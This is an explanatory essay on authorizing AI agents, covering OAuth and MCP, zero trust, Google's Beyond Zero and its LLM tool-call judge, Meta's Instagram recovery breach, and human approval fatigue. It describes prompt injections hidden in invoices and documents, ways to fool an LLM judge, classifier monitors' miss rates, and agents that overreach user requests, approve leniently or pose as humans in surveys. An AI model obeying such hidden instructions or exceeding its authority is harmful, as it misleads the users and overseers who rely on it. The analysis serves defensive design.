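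Drawing on the responses, Fisher and Galluzzo write in their post that shared credentials, static keys and overly broad access have troubled identity specialists for decades, and that the standards developed to address these problems are the foundation for agents too. MCP's July release supports their view. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) finds no fundamentally new concept in any of the release's six changes to authorization. One change requires a client to keep the credentials it gets from one authorization server separate from those it gets from another.

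The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also want to build on existing standards, but they are more open about what is missing. Although MCP was designed for agents, its August 2026 roadmap describes its authorization as "built around a person approving access in a browser". The maintainers write that the caller is increasingly an agent whose user is absent, or one that needs to hand narrower authority to a second agent.

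Authorization in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is optional for now. Under the protocol's July 2026 changes, clients should identify themselves on each request, but this is only a recommendation, and a name that a program gives for itself is not proof of its identity. In their November update, the maintainers promised a working group on agent identity, which will deal with DPoP, workload identity and token exchange. They are also discussing a way to show a server whether a human is present. The next release is due on 30 March 2027.

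The IETF's work is also unfinished. Its working group on workload identity adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own version. That version is still a draft and can change at any time, as can several of the specifications it relies on. A company can use OAuth, token exchange and SPIFFE today, but the parts that would tie an agent's authority to a particular task are the least settled.

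NIST's position is therefore convincing on identity. Existing standards can establish which agent is acting, for whom and with what general rights, and most of the failures in the clerk's office begin because that information is missing. The standards are less useful for deciding whether the agent should make this particular payment.

### Authority that travels with the request

With Hardy's capabilities, each request carries only the authority it needs, so the service does not look up everything the requester is allowed to do.

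An OAuth access token is a partial fix, because it works for one service and a limited set of rights. Within those limits, however, the authority is still ambient, because the agent never has to indicate which permission it means to use. MCP clients must attach the access token to every HTTP request, much as a browser attaches a cookie. If the clerk's agent has one token for reading purchase orders and queuing payments, even a request to read an order carries permission to queue payments.

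Transaction tokens, one of the drafts that Kasselman and colleagues rely on, come closer to a capability. They are meant for services in which many small programs pass a request along. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a log file and reuses it for a transaction with a larger amount. A transaction token is tied to the details of a single transaction, so the programs that receive it can reject a changed amount. Fisher and Galluzzo also mention transaction tokens, along with Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for more detailed permissions. NIST's view is compatible with Hardy's to that extent.

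The same idea could protect the clerk's payments. When a manager approves a purchase order, the purchasing system could issue a token that allows one payment to that supplier's account, up to the approved amount. The agent would have to attach the token to its payment request. An instruction hidden in an invoice could still mislead the agent, but the agent would have no token for paying anyone else. At worst, it would pay an approved supplier an approved sum before the goods arrived. Hossen's check in the test service achieved something similar.

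Somebody has to build the part of the purchasing system that issues the tokens, and the accounting system has to be able to process them. Invoices without a purchase order would have no token and would go back to the clerk. The agent also still needs its own identity, so that the tokens work only for that agent and the log shows which agent used them. Until the purchasing system can issue the tokens, the accounting system has to check each payment against the purchase orders itself.

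## Deciding on each action instead of each login

An accounting system that checks every payment against the purchase orders makes an access decision for every action. Most systems decide far less often, usually only at login. Zero trust makes these decisions more frequent. Some newer designs make one for every action and let a language model make part of the decision.

### What zero trust requires

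Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request while assuming the network is already compromised. Their seven tenets, in plain terms, are as follows.

1. Everything that holds data or does computing counts as a resource to protect, down to small devices that only send readings.
2. A request from inside the company's network has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.
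3. The company grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. The policy takes account of current conditions. These include who or what is making the request and the state of the device, and may include past behaviour, the time of day and any reported attacks.
5. The company monitors the condition of every device and program and trusts none of them by default.
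6. Authentication and authorization come before access, and the company repeats them as the session goes on.
7. The company collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal, and expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defence.

The tenets are vaguer about timing than the definition. The requester may have been evaluated only "sometime recently", and the company's own policy determines when to repeat the evaluation. The policy might require a new check after a set time, when the user requests a new resource or changes an existing one, or when activity looks abnormal. A company could therefore call its system zero trust whether it checks every payment or only checks the clerk at nine and again at noon.

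### The path of one request

NIST divides the policy decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by opening or closing the connection. The enforcement point is typically split too, into a gateway in front of the resource and a small program on the laptop. NIST calls this program a device agent, though it has nothing to do with AI. When the clerk opens the accounting system, the request goes through these steps.

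1. The program on the laptop intercepts the request and sends it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
2. The policy engine gathers its signals. The identity system supplies the clerk's role, and a monitoring system reports whether the laptop has its latest updates, any unapproved software or any known flaws. Other sources supply news of current attacks, logs of recent activity, and the company's own access rules.
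3. The policy engine allows or refuses the request and logs the decision.
4. If it allows the request, the policy administrator sends the laptop and the gateway what they need to connect, such as an address and a session key.
5. The laptop and the gateway open an encrypted connection. The policy administrator closes it when the work is finished, or earlier if the session times out or the clerk fails a repeated login.

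After these steps, the policy engine has decided only that the clerk may connect to the accounting system. Rose and colleagues write that an enforcement point "cannot apply additional policies beyond its location in the flow of traffic". Behind the gateway, reading a purchase order and changing a supplier's bank details are both traffic on an approved connection. Where old systems cannot work with a gateway of their own, one gateway may cover a group of them, which makes the trusted area larger.

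In another arrangement, approved programs run in sealed compartments on the laptop, and the enforcement point refuses requests from any other software there. This would block an unregistered agent running as a script, but not one that works through the approved browser.

### What becomes of the six assumptions

Zero trust removes only one of the six assumptions by design.

| Assumption | What a zero-trust check adds | Result |
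|---|---|---|
| The request comes from inside, so the service can trust it | The same authentication and encryption for every location | Removed |
| The session is the user's, so the user meant it | Repeated logins during the session | Kept, because a login confirms who the user is and not what they want |
| The program is a known one, so its behaviour is known | Checks on versions, updates and approval | Kept for agents, whose behaviour also depends on what they read |
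| A person is present and using judgment | A second factor, such as a code from a phone | Kept after the moment of login |
| Actions come at human pace | Comparison with past behaviour, if the company sets it up | Kept unless the policy includes a limit |
| The named account holder is responsible | A log of each access decision | Kept unless the agent has its own identity |

NIST's model does have room for agents. It uses the word "subject" for whoever makes a request, and that includes programs.

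Even so, a correctly identified agent on a healthy device may request an action that it is allowed to take but should not. When a false invoice leads the clerk's agent to queue a payment, every signal the policy engine checks is favourable.

### Support tickets and an old "allow" decision

The problem gets worse when a system relies on a decision it made earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a company whose agent sorts customers' support tickets and calls internal tools to look up their accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at startup. An attacker later takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on stored authorization decisions, it can call sensitive account-management functions that should require a new check each time. The company also hasn't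 separated this agent from the ones that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to those and reaches customer data and money.

Engineers routinely store and reuse a decision because checking again takes time and usually gives the same result. This is also fairly safe with people, because the clerk at ten o'clock is nearly always the same person, with the same intentions, as at nine. But an agent can change course between one call and the next because of a ticket it has read.

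The agencies recommend verifying identity and authorization through a central policy decision point on every request. This is good advice, but repeating the check helps only if the result can change from one request to the next. If the policy allows the support agent to use the account-management functions without further conditions, every request to use them will pass. The policy also has to depend on something specific to the request, such as whether the account the agent is trying to change belongs to the customer who sent the ticket.

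### From applications to single actions

Google has proposed a design for deciding on each action across a whole company. In *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski (2026) argue that BeyondCorp, Google's own version of zero trust, depends on three assumptions that are no longer good enough: that people are the ones accessing data, that they act at human speed, and that the application is the right boundary for trust. They report that agents are straining Google's older infrastructure with tens of millions of actions per second, and warn about agents' ambient authority.

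BeyondCorp moved the access boundary from the network to the application. Beyond Zero would move it to each action on a resource, whether the request arrives through a web page, an API or MCP.

A decision this narrow needs a lot of background information. Valente and Zalewski propose collecting it in an Enterprise Security World Model, which draws on personnel records, project plans and past usage. The model holds each person's or agent's role and current assignments, and records who controls each agent. It might record that an employee is working only on customers A, B and C. It also holds a sensitivity rating for each document. AI would prepare most of this in advance, because a user who opens a file will not wait while a model reads it. A second stream covers current activity, including the agents' prompts, plans and tool calls.

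Two layers of control then apply to each action. The paper calls the first layer the "floor", a set of fixed policies that always apply. The second, the "ceiling", uses AI judgment to add further checks when an action is unusual or risky. Some checks run quickly enough to block the action. Subtler patterns, such as somebody opening 500% more files than their colleagues, need slower analysis. Valente and Zalewski expect such investigations to take minutes instead of hours or days. That is an improvement, but the clerk's agent could queue the whole week's payments in those minutes.

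The system then allows the action, denies it or issues a challenge. A challenge might require the user to explain why they need a file, touch a security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval. These challenges vary in how well they work against an agent, which can write a plausible explanation for almost anything but cannot touch a key. If the risk seems serious, the system can impose a containment, which withdraws some or all of the user's access. Some containments end only after the security team has interviewed the user and their manager.

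### SalesGenie and the strategy document

Valente and Zalewski illustrate the difference with SalesGenie, an internal agent that has permission to read sales reports. An employee prompts it, and it tries to query a highly sensitive strategic planning document in Google Drive.

Under BeyondCorp, the system confirms that the agent and the employee both have valid certificates, authorized identities and permission to read sales reports, so it allows the query.

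Under Beyond Zero, the system also uses information about the employee's work and the document. The employee handles only financial services accounts in the Northeast, and their risk score is raised because they recently tried several times to open material unrelated to that work. The document has the company's highest confidentiality rating because someone could use it for insider trading, and normally only the strategy and finance teams open it. A policy requires a valid work assignment to open anything with that rating, and the employee doesn't have one.

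The system therefore challenges the employee to confirm that they intended the agent to open the document, and then to get approval from the team that owns it. Meanwhile, a slower analysis examines the employee's other recent activity. In the example, the employee fails both challenges and the analysis finds signs of an attempt to take data out of the company, so the system contains the employee. Valente and Zalewski expect the system to make nearly all such decisions without a human reviewer.

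The example makes a convincing case that checking the application alone is weak protection, but a less convincing one that AI judgment is needed at the moment of access. A fixed rule stops SalesGenie by denying access without a work assignment. An ordinary list of permitted readers would also have stopped it, if someone had kept the list accurate. The AI mainly helps by rating the documents and tracking assignments, which nobody in a large company has time to do by hand.

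If text in another document had misled SalesGenie, the employee might have known nothing about the query. Asking for confirmation lets the employee disown it, but the query may still count towards a risk score attached to the employee's name. The new design would then still rely on the assumption that the account holder is responsible.

### A design without results

Valente and Zalewski give no figures on how many attacks the system stops, how often it is wrong, or how much delay it adds. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) write in *Going Beyond Zero*, Google's July announcement of the paper, that early internal prototypes and deployments are "showing improved access abuse detection". They give no figures either, but promise later papers with data from the implementation. Google appears not to have published any of these by early December. *What is Beyond Zero?* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) still pointed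 readers to the original paper in mid-October.

Some of the system evidently exists. According to InfoQ's *Beyond Zero*, a news article about the paper and its reception, Valente has written on LinkedIn that Google was well ahead of other companies in authorizing every action at scale. That makes the design more credible than a thought experiment, but outsiders still cannot judge how well it works.

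### A judge in front of the agent's tools

Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a narrower form of the idea, a service already available in preview that checks each tool call before the agent makes it. When the agent's model proposes a call, a gateway intercepts it and sends it to a second language model, together with the user's request, the conversation so far and the company's rules in plain English. The second model is the policy decision point, and it checks whether the call fits the user's request and whether it breaks any rule. If the call fails either check, the gateway, which is the enforcement point, returns a denial to the agent in place of the proposed call.

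*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. One rule keeps quarterly results inside the company until the earnings announcement, so the judge allows an email to the company's controller but blocks one to an outside investor. When the agent then reads a planning document with a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a folder, the judge blocks the deletion because the user never requested it.

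NIST's signals cannot detect this last case. The agent has the right to delete drafts, so only comparing the deletion with the user's request shows that anything is wrong. The comparison works less well when the request is vague. Google Cloud gives the example of a user who tells an agent to read the morning's email and "process what you can", which could cover many actions. The clerk's instruction is similarly vague, and a payment on a false invoice fits it.

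Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary because a language model produces them. It recommends a trial period in which the judge records verdicts without enforcing them, and tells customers to keep their other controls. The service also does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them. A company that relies on the judge has to turn streaming off, or the judge will not check some of its agents' calls.

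### Should a model decide who gets access?

Much of the reaction to Beyond Zero was hostile to AI making access decisions. One commenter quoted by InfoQ wrote, "Non-deterministic access controls are a terrible idea." Traditional access control gives the same result for the same request under the same rules, so an engineer can test a decision beforehand and an auditor can reconstruct it afterwards. A language model may allow a request one day and refuse the same request the next, and its written explanation may not be the actual reason for the difference.

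Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose a design closer to this tradition. They work for SuperAgentX AI, a company in this business, and theirs too is a proposal. It reduces each request to a principal (whoever is acting), an action, a resource and a context. A fixed program called the policy kernel, separate from the agent's reasoning, then evaluates the request:

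Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

Here q is the request and Π is the set of written policies. The result is a decision, d, and a set of obligations, Γ, such as getting a person's approval or writing an audit record. For the clerk's agent, the decision might be to allow a payment, with an obligation to notify the clerk.

Even in this design, separate components can supply threat warnings and risk scores to the kernel, and an AI model could produce those scores. But each score would be a recorded input to a fixed rule, so an auditor could rerun the rule with the same score and get the same decision. Beyond Zero's quick checks are similar because they use attributes that AI has prepared in advance. NIST's zero trust already allowed for measures of unusual behaviour in 2020, so the old model was less purely rule-bound than its defenders suggest.

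The critics are right about the decisions that matter most, and a rule that can be written exactly should be written as code. Google Cloud's examples include a ban on automatic refunds above $75. One line of ordinary code can check that, and no persuasive wording in a request will change the result. A language model is better suited to a rule such as keeping unreleased results inside the company, because no short piece of code can recognise every way of describing the results.

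Attackers can also target the judge. Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to zero trust, and a language model adds another way to attempt it. Google's judge receives the conversation history. If that includes documents the agent has read, hostile text in them also reaches the judge. The second model in Chrome sees only a description of the proposed action, so it has less information but is harder to influence.

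Google answers that the judge sits on top of the fixed controls, so someone who fools it gains only what those controls would have allowed anyway. This works as long as AI can only add restrictions, but in Beyond Zero it can also loosen them. If the model rates the strategy document as ordinary, the fixed rule about highly confidential documents never applies to it. Valente and Zalewski also imagine letting the system skip security-key checks it considers unnecessary, and describe an "access bubble" that can grow as well as shrink. An organisation adopting the design would do better to let AI tighten access on its own and require a person or a fixed rule to loosen it.

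### Who can do this outside Google

Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design software company Canva, likes the aims of Beyond Zero but calls the paper "aspirational". According to InfoQ, he points out that Google has deployed Beyond Zero only internally and has not yet built every component. He advises other companies not to try to be Google.

He has a point about the data, because the SalesGenie decision needed an accurate record of who was working on what, and a rating for every document. In many companies, the personnel system still lists people under the job they had last year. An automated check based on such records would refuse people access to their new work and still allow access to their old work. InfoQ adds that small security teams would struggle with false alarms, auditing and cost.

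A product such as Google Cloud's judge saves a company much of the work of building its own system, but it has far less information. It works from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the company's rules. If a rule depends on the date of the earnings announcement, somebody has to put that date in the agent's instructions. The product has no built-in record of assignments like the one used to catch SalesGenie.

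Another obstacle is that most business software does not let an outside system approve individual actions. A company that rents online accounting software can usually control who logs in, but it may have no way to add its own check before a payment goes through. Valente and Zalewski ask software suppliers to support such checks as a standard feature. They also want an agreed way to label every request with the agent, the person who controls it and the task.

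Until suppliers do this, a company can run the check on the agent's side, as Google Cloud does. This works best when the agent uses tools with clear names and fields. A call to a payment tool includes the supplier and the amount, so a gateway can compare them with a purchase order. An agent that works through the clerk's browser produces clicks and keystrokes instead, and its actions may bypass the gateway. This is a strong reason to give agents such tools and keep them out of people's browsers.

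### How fine to make the rules

A narrower rule limits a misled agent more, but the system needs more information to apply it. The illustrative table below shows this trade-off for an agent that processes 40 invoices, each with one purchase order to read and one payment to queue.

| The rule covers | Decisions | What a hidden instruction could still cause in the accounting system |
|---|---|---|
| The application | 1 | Anything the clerk's account can do there, including changing a supplier's bank details |
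| Two functions: reading purchase orders and queuing payments | 2 | A payment of any amount to any supplier on file |
| Individual suppliers with an open purchase order | 80 | A payment of any amount to one of those suppliers |
| The exact supplier, bank account and amount on an approved order | 80 | An early payment of an approved sum |

Replacing the rule on the application with rules on two functions removes the worst outcome and takes almost no effort. The exact match requires no more decisions than the supplier rule, but it needs a connection to the purchasing system and a purchase order that the agent cannot edit. That extra work is justified for payments, but a rule on the function is probably enough for reading purchase orders.

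None of these rules needs a language model. The clerk's company might still use one to look for invoices that match an order but contain odd text, such as instructions to software. The model should be able to hold a payment but not to approve one that the fixed rule has refused.

### What to prepare in advance

A computer can easily make eighty decisions if each one only compares a few stored values. The decisions become slow and expensive if each one requires a call to a language model. Beyond Zero therefore prepares its attributes beforehand, and most organisations would have to do the same.

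But a prepared attribute also records an earlier decision, which may be out of date. A document that a model rated harmless last night may contain next quarter's results this morning, and an employee's assignment may have ended on Friday. If the system keeps using the old values, it repeats the support-ticket agent's mistake. Each attribute therefore needs an expiry time, and certain events should cancel it at once, such as an edit to the document or a change in the employee's job. The clerk's agent can use a day-old list of approved suppliers, but it should get a supplier's bank details from the accounting system at each payment, because a fraudster would want to change them.

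### When the decision service fails

Designers of a system that checks every action have to choose in advance whether it refuses everything or allows everything when it cannot get a decision. Refusing everything is safer for data and money, but a fault in one central service could then halt the whole company. Allowing everything keeps people working but gives an attacker a reason to cause the fault.

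The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer, and that a system keep some functions running when others fail. In practice, this means deciding separately for each action whether the agent continues or stops. During an outage, the clerk's agent could keep reading purchase orders for ten minutes under its last approval. Payments would be held, since a supplier can nearly always wait until the afternoon. A hospital ordering blood would need a person with the authority to approve orders by hand, because it can't wait.

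The same choice arises, less obviously, when a judge times out, returns an answer the gateway cannot read, or receives a kind of request it does not cover, such as one for a streamed response. The software may treat each of these as permission unless someone has decided otherwise.

### The price of false alarms

Beyond Zero's examples show how easily ordinary work can look suspicious. In one, a system administrator looks up basic questions about a system they should know well, then carries out a rapid series of operations that suggests help from an AI agent. The administrator must then touch a security key. But experienced administrators often look up basic things, and rapid operations are normal in a company that has adopted agents. Touching a key takes only a second, so this false alarm causes little disruption. A false alarm that leads to containment is more disruptive, because the containment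 ends only after an interview.

When almost all requests are legitimate, most of an AI judge's alarms are typically false. As an invented example, suppose the clerk's agent queues 2,000 payments a year, two of them wrong, and the judge stops 90% of wrong payments and 2% of correct ones. On average it will stop 1.8 wrong payments and about 40 correct ones a year, or roughly 22 false alarms for every real catch. That may be acceptable for payments, since 40 phone calls a year cost less than one large fraud. But if the same judge checked every email the agent opened, people would soon stop taking its alarms seriously.

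Fixed rules raise false alarms too. The exact match refuses every invoice without a purchase order, which may be a third of all invoices at a company that often buys things informally. But those refusals are predictable, and the company can reduce them by issuing more purchase orders. An AI judge's false alarm rate can't be calculated from rules, so the company has to measure it in a trial. Running the judge for several weeks without enforcement, as Google advises, would show the clerk's company how many payments it would have held and how many of those were wrong. But with only two wrong payments a year, the trial will measure the false alarm rate much better than the share of wrong payments the judge catches.

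## Redesigning steps that assumed a person

Suppose a supplier emails a company's clerk the day before a large payment and asks to be paid into a new bank account. Under the company's written procedure, the clerk enters the new details and a manager approves the change. An agent can enter the details in seconds, and the entry in the accounting system will look the same. But much of the procedure's safety came from things the clerk did that nobody had written down.

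### What the clerk added

The clerk would probably find the timing odd and phone the supplier. Even an unsuspecting clerk might put the job off until after lunch, because changing bank details is a nuisance and a mistake would be embarrassing. A colleague might ask about it in the meantime. A clerk who believed every such email would still get too tired to make more than a limited number of changes in a day. The clerk would also expect to be blamed if the money went to a stranger.

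An agent offers none of this reliably. Hossen tested two models with a request for the wrong account and only one refused, so a company can lose this protection when it changes models.

Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, compare language models with workers at a drive-through restaurant. Even overworked staff don't hand over the cash drawer to a customer who asks for it, which Schneier and Raghavan attribute to people's general instincts, what they learn from others, and training for the particular situation. Models also lack what Schneier and Raghavan call an "interruption reflex", which they consider an engineering deficiency. They think resistance to prompt injection needs fundamental advances in AI science. If they are right, a designer can build a pause into the workflow now, without waiting for a model that can't be fooled.

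The practical method is to go through the procedure with the person who does the job and ask what would make them stop. The clerk might say they always call the number already on file to check new bank details. The accounting system can then enforce that habit by refusing to pay into a new account until someone other than the agent has recorded the call.

### Controls that counted on people

Some written protections also depended on people. Separation of duties divides a risky task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, one employee adds a supplier and another approves the payment. A dishonest employee has to persuade a colleague, and an honest mistake has to get past two people. If both employees hand their parts to agents, the company still has two accounts and two approvals on record. But the agents may run on the same model and read the same invoice, so one instruction hidden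 in it could mislead both.

A second approval relies on the approver looking at the request and being willing to refuse it. In an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, an agent called Claudius sold goods to customers and gave out discounts and free items too readily. Anthropic added a chief executive agent, Seymour, to approve Claudius's financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled the number of refunds. A company that counted Seymour as an independent approver would overestimate its protection.

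Presence tests, such as a puzzle on a web page or a code sent to a phone, rely on the assumption that only a person can pass them. Researchers who study agents now face this problem too. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed software developers about their coding agents and had to ask each respondent whether they were human. Five submissions came from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. The team also rejected one that gave identical ratings across five sets of questions and included an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:". Tests that require a physical act, like the security key in some of Google's automated challenges, are harder for an agent to pass, but they show only that someone was there, who may not have read what they were approving.

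Explicit rate limits usually target one kind of abuse, such as password guessing, and ordinary work is limited only by how fast a person can do it. A company may cap each payment at $10,000 without capping the number of payments. Per-account limits also stop working as intended when the company runs fifty agents, each with its own account, because the total allowed is then fifty times as high.

### Meta's support assistant

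In spring 2026, outsiders took over Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted support tool run by Meta, Instagram's owner. The tool did work that support staff would otherwise do, and it could change who controlled an account.

Meta had good reasons to automate account recovery. The blog Cybersecguru, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2026), wrote that recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) credits AI with making recovery faster and simpler. It also reports that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the United States and Canada that year.

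In March 2026, Meta released its AI support assistant worldwide (Meta, 2026). The assistant could reset passwords and update profile settings, and it typically responded in under five seconds. Meta's *Customer support* page also lists changing contact information as one of the assistant's uses. Meta had begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in, starting with certain cases in the United States and Canada. These people have no session, so the recovery process has to establish in some other way that they own the account.

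Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a failure that Meta discovered on 31 May in High Touch Support, a tool that helps people who are locked out of Instagram. A user could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system was supposed to confirm that the email address the user gave was the one on the account, but it didn't check this properly and sent reset links to addresses unconnected with the accounts. According to KrebsOnSecurity, intruders briefly defaced the Obama White House's old account and that of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

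The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, and dates the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it. The trouble may have started earlier. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a 404 Media report that people on Telegram had been discussing the flaw since March.

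The number of accounts stolen may be lower. In the Nebraska letter, Meta describes its count of 37 people in that state as an upper bound, because some owners may have reset their own passwords through the tool. The count covers only accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in, such as a code from a phone.

The evidence suggests that two-factor authentication did not prevent the resets in the Instagram attack but did prevent the logins that would have followed. International Business Times UK ran the headline *Instagram Hackers Bypass Two-Factor Authentication Using AI Video Generators* (2026), but KrebsOnSecurity reported, based on the hackers' own statement, that they had failed against accounts with any form of it. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to explain that attackers could request resets for protected accounts but did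 not take them over. Meta's letter supports this version. After a reset, the intruder could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication.

The diagnosis is also in dispute. International Business Times UK reported that security researchers considered the case a textbook prompt injection. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) calls it a confused deputy, because the assistant could change accounts without confirming who was asking. Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate part of the code. "Confused deputy" fits Meta's account better than "prompt injection", since the stranger made the request openly rather than hiding it in something the assistant was reading. Meta's explanation also shifts the blame away from its AI, but if it is accurate, the system needed ordinary code to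 compare two email addresses, not a more suspicious model.

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem and cancelled the reset links that the faulty code had produced. It required a new authentication check for every potentially affected account and told the owners to reset their passwords. Before bringing the tool back, Meta planned to fix the email check so that it runs before any reset starts. It also began reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

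Human support staff might have failed too. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told KrebsOnSecurity that they can also be tricked into giving strangers access to an account. The fair comparison is with a hurried support worker using the same faulty system, who would surely have let some of these requests through.

The difference is more in how long the failure could continue. *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support* (Paganini, 2026) points out that AI can repeat a mistake thousands of times without growing tired or suspicious or asking a supervisor. Meta's total averages roughly 450 accounts a day between the two dates in the Maine notice, though the resets may have been concentrated near the end. Some human support workers receiving that many odd requests would probably have mentioned them to each other. Victims also said they had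 no way to escalate their problem to a human, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

### Asking a person to approve

The usual way to put human judgment back is to have the agent ask before it acts. In its post on agent identity, NIST warns that relying too heavily on this creates "a severe risk of consent fatigue". It compares the problem to attacks in which a thief with a stolen password sends login requests to the owner's phone until the owner accepts one. An agent that asks too often similarly trains its user to click "allow" to keep the work moving. The approval is still recorded under the user's name, but it no longer shows that they agreed to anything. If the agent asks for the user's password, it can also use it to impersonate them.

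Most published data on approvals come from software development, where agents have been asking for permission the longest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (early 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These rates alone don't show that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

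An experiment in the August article is stronger evidence. An outside company had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action, stopped 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that the classifier had allowed.

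Anthropic was using these results to justify replacing its users' approvals with the classifier. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and developers might be more careful with their own files. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more alert than usual.

People did better in an experiment with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action approved 40% of these. They approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's trip only 21% of the time. Yan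 described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient, and the session was short. Both probably helped, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say how much.

Real requests are often much less clear. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most requests in working products show a raw command on a single line. Some give no context, so the user is "essentially guessing". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do to the files.

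Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful either. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the team controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved actions without close review. Developers who inspected the exact code changes were an exception for several risky kinds of action, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

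Letting people set rules in advance didn't solve the problem either. Yan had another group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action before the day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, postponing most of the decisions, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. For private data, "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and no useful ones, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. People in every group said they felt highly in control, so a company can't judge its approval process by asking users whether they are comfortable with it.

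### How much time each decision gets

The time that approvals take is easy to estimate. If n agents each take a actions a day, a share f of those actions needs approval, and each review takes s seconds, the reviewer needs this much time a day:

T = n × a × f × s

If each agent takes 400 actions a day and the company flags 10% of them for review, one agent creates 40 reviews a day and fifty agents create 2,000. In Yan's experiment, the participants who approved every action took 142 seconds over 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. Comparing a payment with its invoice and purchase order might take 60 seconds.

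| | Reviews a day | Time at 8 seconds each | Time at 60 seconds each | Time per review if the reviewer has one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent, 10% flagged | 40 | 5 minutes | 40 minutes | 90 seconds |
| 50 agents, 10% flagged | 2,000 | 4 hours 27 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes | 1.8 seconds |
| 50 agents, 0.4% flagged | 80 | 11 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes | 45 seconds |

Carefully reviewing one agent's requests is manageable, but reviewing those of fifty agents would take more than four people working full time. If the company leaves it to one manager with an hour to spare, each decision gets 1.8 seconds. The manager will also have gone through 50 requests within the first two minutes, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests.

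The last row shows what happens when a filter reduces the number of requests. Its 0.4% is the share of harmless actions that an early version of Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked. A faster first stage had flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage cleared most of those. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous actions, raising the share that got through from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far. The manager in the last row has time to read each request, but some dangerous actions will never reach them for review.

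Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and writes that the classifier does not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems. In August it still recommended that people review important changes to production themselves. Its experiment is consistent with that advice, because the classifier beat people who were clicking through requests. Neither figure measures how well someone reviews with three decisions a day and ten minutes for each. A company should try to give its reviewers that few decisions and that much time, and the controls below help by removing decisions that a person doesn't need to make.

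### Controls that need fewer approvals

**Checks in code.** A fixed check suits any condition that someone can state exactly, such as Meta's requirement that two email addresses match. The agent must have no way to waive the check, and a person shouldn't be able to waive it just because they are in a hurry. Anthropic's classifier has a similar category of "hard denies", which covers sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. The company soon learns when a check is too strict, because honest requests fail and people complain. A missing check is harder to notice. Meta's tool seemed to work well for six weeks because everyone who used it got their link. The company therefore has to test every route to the protected action, including old ones that the agent doesn't normally use.

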